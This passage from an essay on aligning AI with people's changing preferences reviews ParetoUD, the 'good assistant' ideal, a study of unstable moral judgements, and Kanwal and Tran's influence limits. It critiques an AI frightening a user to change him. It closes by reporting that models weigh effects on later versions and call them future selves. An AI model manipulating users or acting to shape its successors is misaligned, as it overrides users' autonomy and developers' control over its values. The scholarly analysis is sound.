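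ParetoUD also protects people less than its caution suggests. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims to. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because each of his reachable selves prefers the result to inaction. Carroll and colleagues find the policy hard to assess. The policy passes because the rule compares outcomes and has no test for whether frightening someone is an acceptable way to change them.

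Because every reachable self has a veto, the rule becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive. Suppose Ana's assistant could turn her into a devotee of the cult, although it never would. The devotee is then a reachable self, so the assistant may not arrange debates for Ana if the devotee would rate them worse than inaction. A less persuasive assistant that couldn't turn her into a devotee could arrange them. It seems wrong for a self who will never exist to block something harmless just because the AI could create that self.

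A rule meant to favour no self also depends on what counts as inaction. There is no obvious way to do nothing with a news feed, since even a list in date order shows some stories before others. Suppose a company inherits a feed full of conspiracy theories and treats leaving it unchanged as inaction. The converted Bob could then veto any attempt to clean it up, so the rule would in practice favour whichever self is happiest with the way things already are.

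### The ideal of a good assistant

If people's preferences change only because they are finding out what they wanted all along, an AI could aim at the preferences they would have if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts this as a partial solution but argues that it fails for genuine changes of value. People may drift into new values, adopt them deliberately, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones, so more information gives the AI no reason to favour either. Combining the preferences of a person's different selves raises Pettigrew's question of how to weight them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it ignores the practical unity that makes those selves one person.

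They propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy any set of preferences. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone values, or assume that what they want in one situation carries over to another. When a choice is hard and the options seem incomparable, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the person's values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating the person or holding them back. It respects other people, so it may refuse to help someone harm them.

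This suits Ana well. A good assistant would find her a retreat and some worthy opponents to debate, tell her how each might affect her, and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't first need to work out whether her 6 or her 9 is the correct rating. People help their friends in much the same way without a theory of changing selves, which Carroll and colleagues also find somewhat reassuring.

But the ideal depends on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways of changing someone, for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann's work on legitimate value change. Good assistants could still disagree about Alice's request for fast food. One might follow her original instruction because she gave it for exactly this occasion, while another might grant the new request because adults can change their minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to agree on the standards, and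 they suggest training assistants on people's judgements about good assistance, as the moral graph experiment began to do. A human assistant with a mistaken view of acceptable influence affects one employer, but a widely used AI system would apply the same mistake to all its users, which makes it more important that people can revise the standards later.

### Telling a change of values from noise

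All these proposals assume that an AI can tell when someone's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, examined how stable people's moral judgements are when used as training data. They asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

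Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who considered more features also gave less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were not pure noise, since they were related to how people made their decisions.

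The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests some change in how people were deciding, in addition to their inconsistency from one answer to the next.

Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks to predict individual participants' choices, to see how this instability affects an AI system. Error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points but made more errors overall. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

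People who relied on fewer features as the sessions went on are the hardest to interpret. If they were tired and taking shortcuts, an AI should prefer their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should prefer the later ones. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues argue that developers also need to collect people's reasons. That would help, though a tired person can invent a reason for a shortcut.

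The study covered two weeks of imaginary decisions and wasn't designed to include experiences such as becoming a parent or joining a monastery, so it can't show how often people's values change deeply. It does establish how much people's answers ordinarily vary, which a system would have to distinguish from real changes of value. An assistant that always followed the latest answer would often mistake uncertainty about a difficult question for a change of values, while one that averaged all the answers would be slow to notice when Ana had really changed her mind.

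### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, begin from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, because people form their preferences partly through interacting with tools, media and one another. They therefore want to govern the influence rather than eliminate it. Their system would maximize an estimate of a person's well-being over time, but only through policies that meet certain conditions, which they call meta-preferences. There are five:

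- Inner coherence: the system limits conflict between layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person, looking back at the end, is not too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: the system limits how far and how fast it moves the person's preferences away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it does not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what the person wants.
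- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Bob looks back with satisfaction after his conversion, and Ana would do the same after her year with the cult leader. Kanwal and Tran need the other conditions to exclude such cases. Epistemic integrity might protect Bob, if the conspiracy theories are false. It is less effective against the egoist novel, which changes its readers without telling them anything untrue.

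Preventing unlimited drift depends mostly on bounded influence. A limit on the size of each step would not be enough, because Ana could still go from 0 to 10 on the scale of impartiality two points at a time. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a budget that limits the sum of the distances between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at each step. This stops unlimited drift, but oddly, it can count a mild, lasting enthusiasm the same as a brief upheaval. If an assistant helps Ana acquire a taste for music that puts her 2 points from the baseline for ten steps, it uses up 20 points of the budget. If it moves her 10 points and she returns after two steps, it also uses up 20.

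The formula also compares averages, which can hide a policy's influence. Suppose a policy is equally likely to make Ana devout or hostile to religion, and the baseline would leave her halfway between. If numbers represent her preferences, the two outcomes can average out to the baseline, and the policy will seem to have no influence on her. Comparing the full range of outcomes would avoid this particular fault.

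As with ParetoUD, the choice of baseline matters a lot. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's life would otherwise include addiction or violence, because the limit would then protect what most needs to change. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. This is sensible, but someone must first decide how a good tutor would affect a pupil's values.

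Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and leave the baseline, the distance measure and the permitted amounts of influence for later work. They did not test the proposal on users or in simulation. Its main advantage over the eight objectives is that it can combine several partial safeguards. A policy that satisfies a manipulated later self may still fail because it moved her too fast or misled her. But a budget high enough to allow a religious conversion will also allow some forms of indoctrination, unless developers have a separate way to tell the two apart.

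### Models whose values come from training

AI models' values can also change, since developers shape their behaviour through training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company intends for its model Claude, and is used in Claude's training. Claude's endorsement of the document is therefore partly a product of that training, like the approval of Paul's vampires, and Anthropic accepts that it is not strong evidence that the company chose the right values. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would have persisted despite training towards agreement. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers set for current models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones, even though developers describe their guidelines as provisional. Models may contribute to this lock-in themselves. According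 to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, they sometimes take account of how their behaviour will affect later versions when they act, and some models describe those versions as their future selves.
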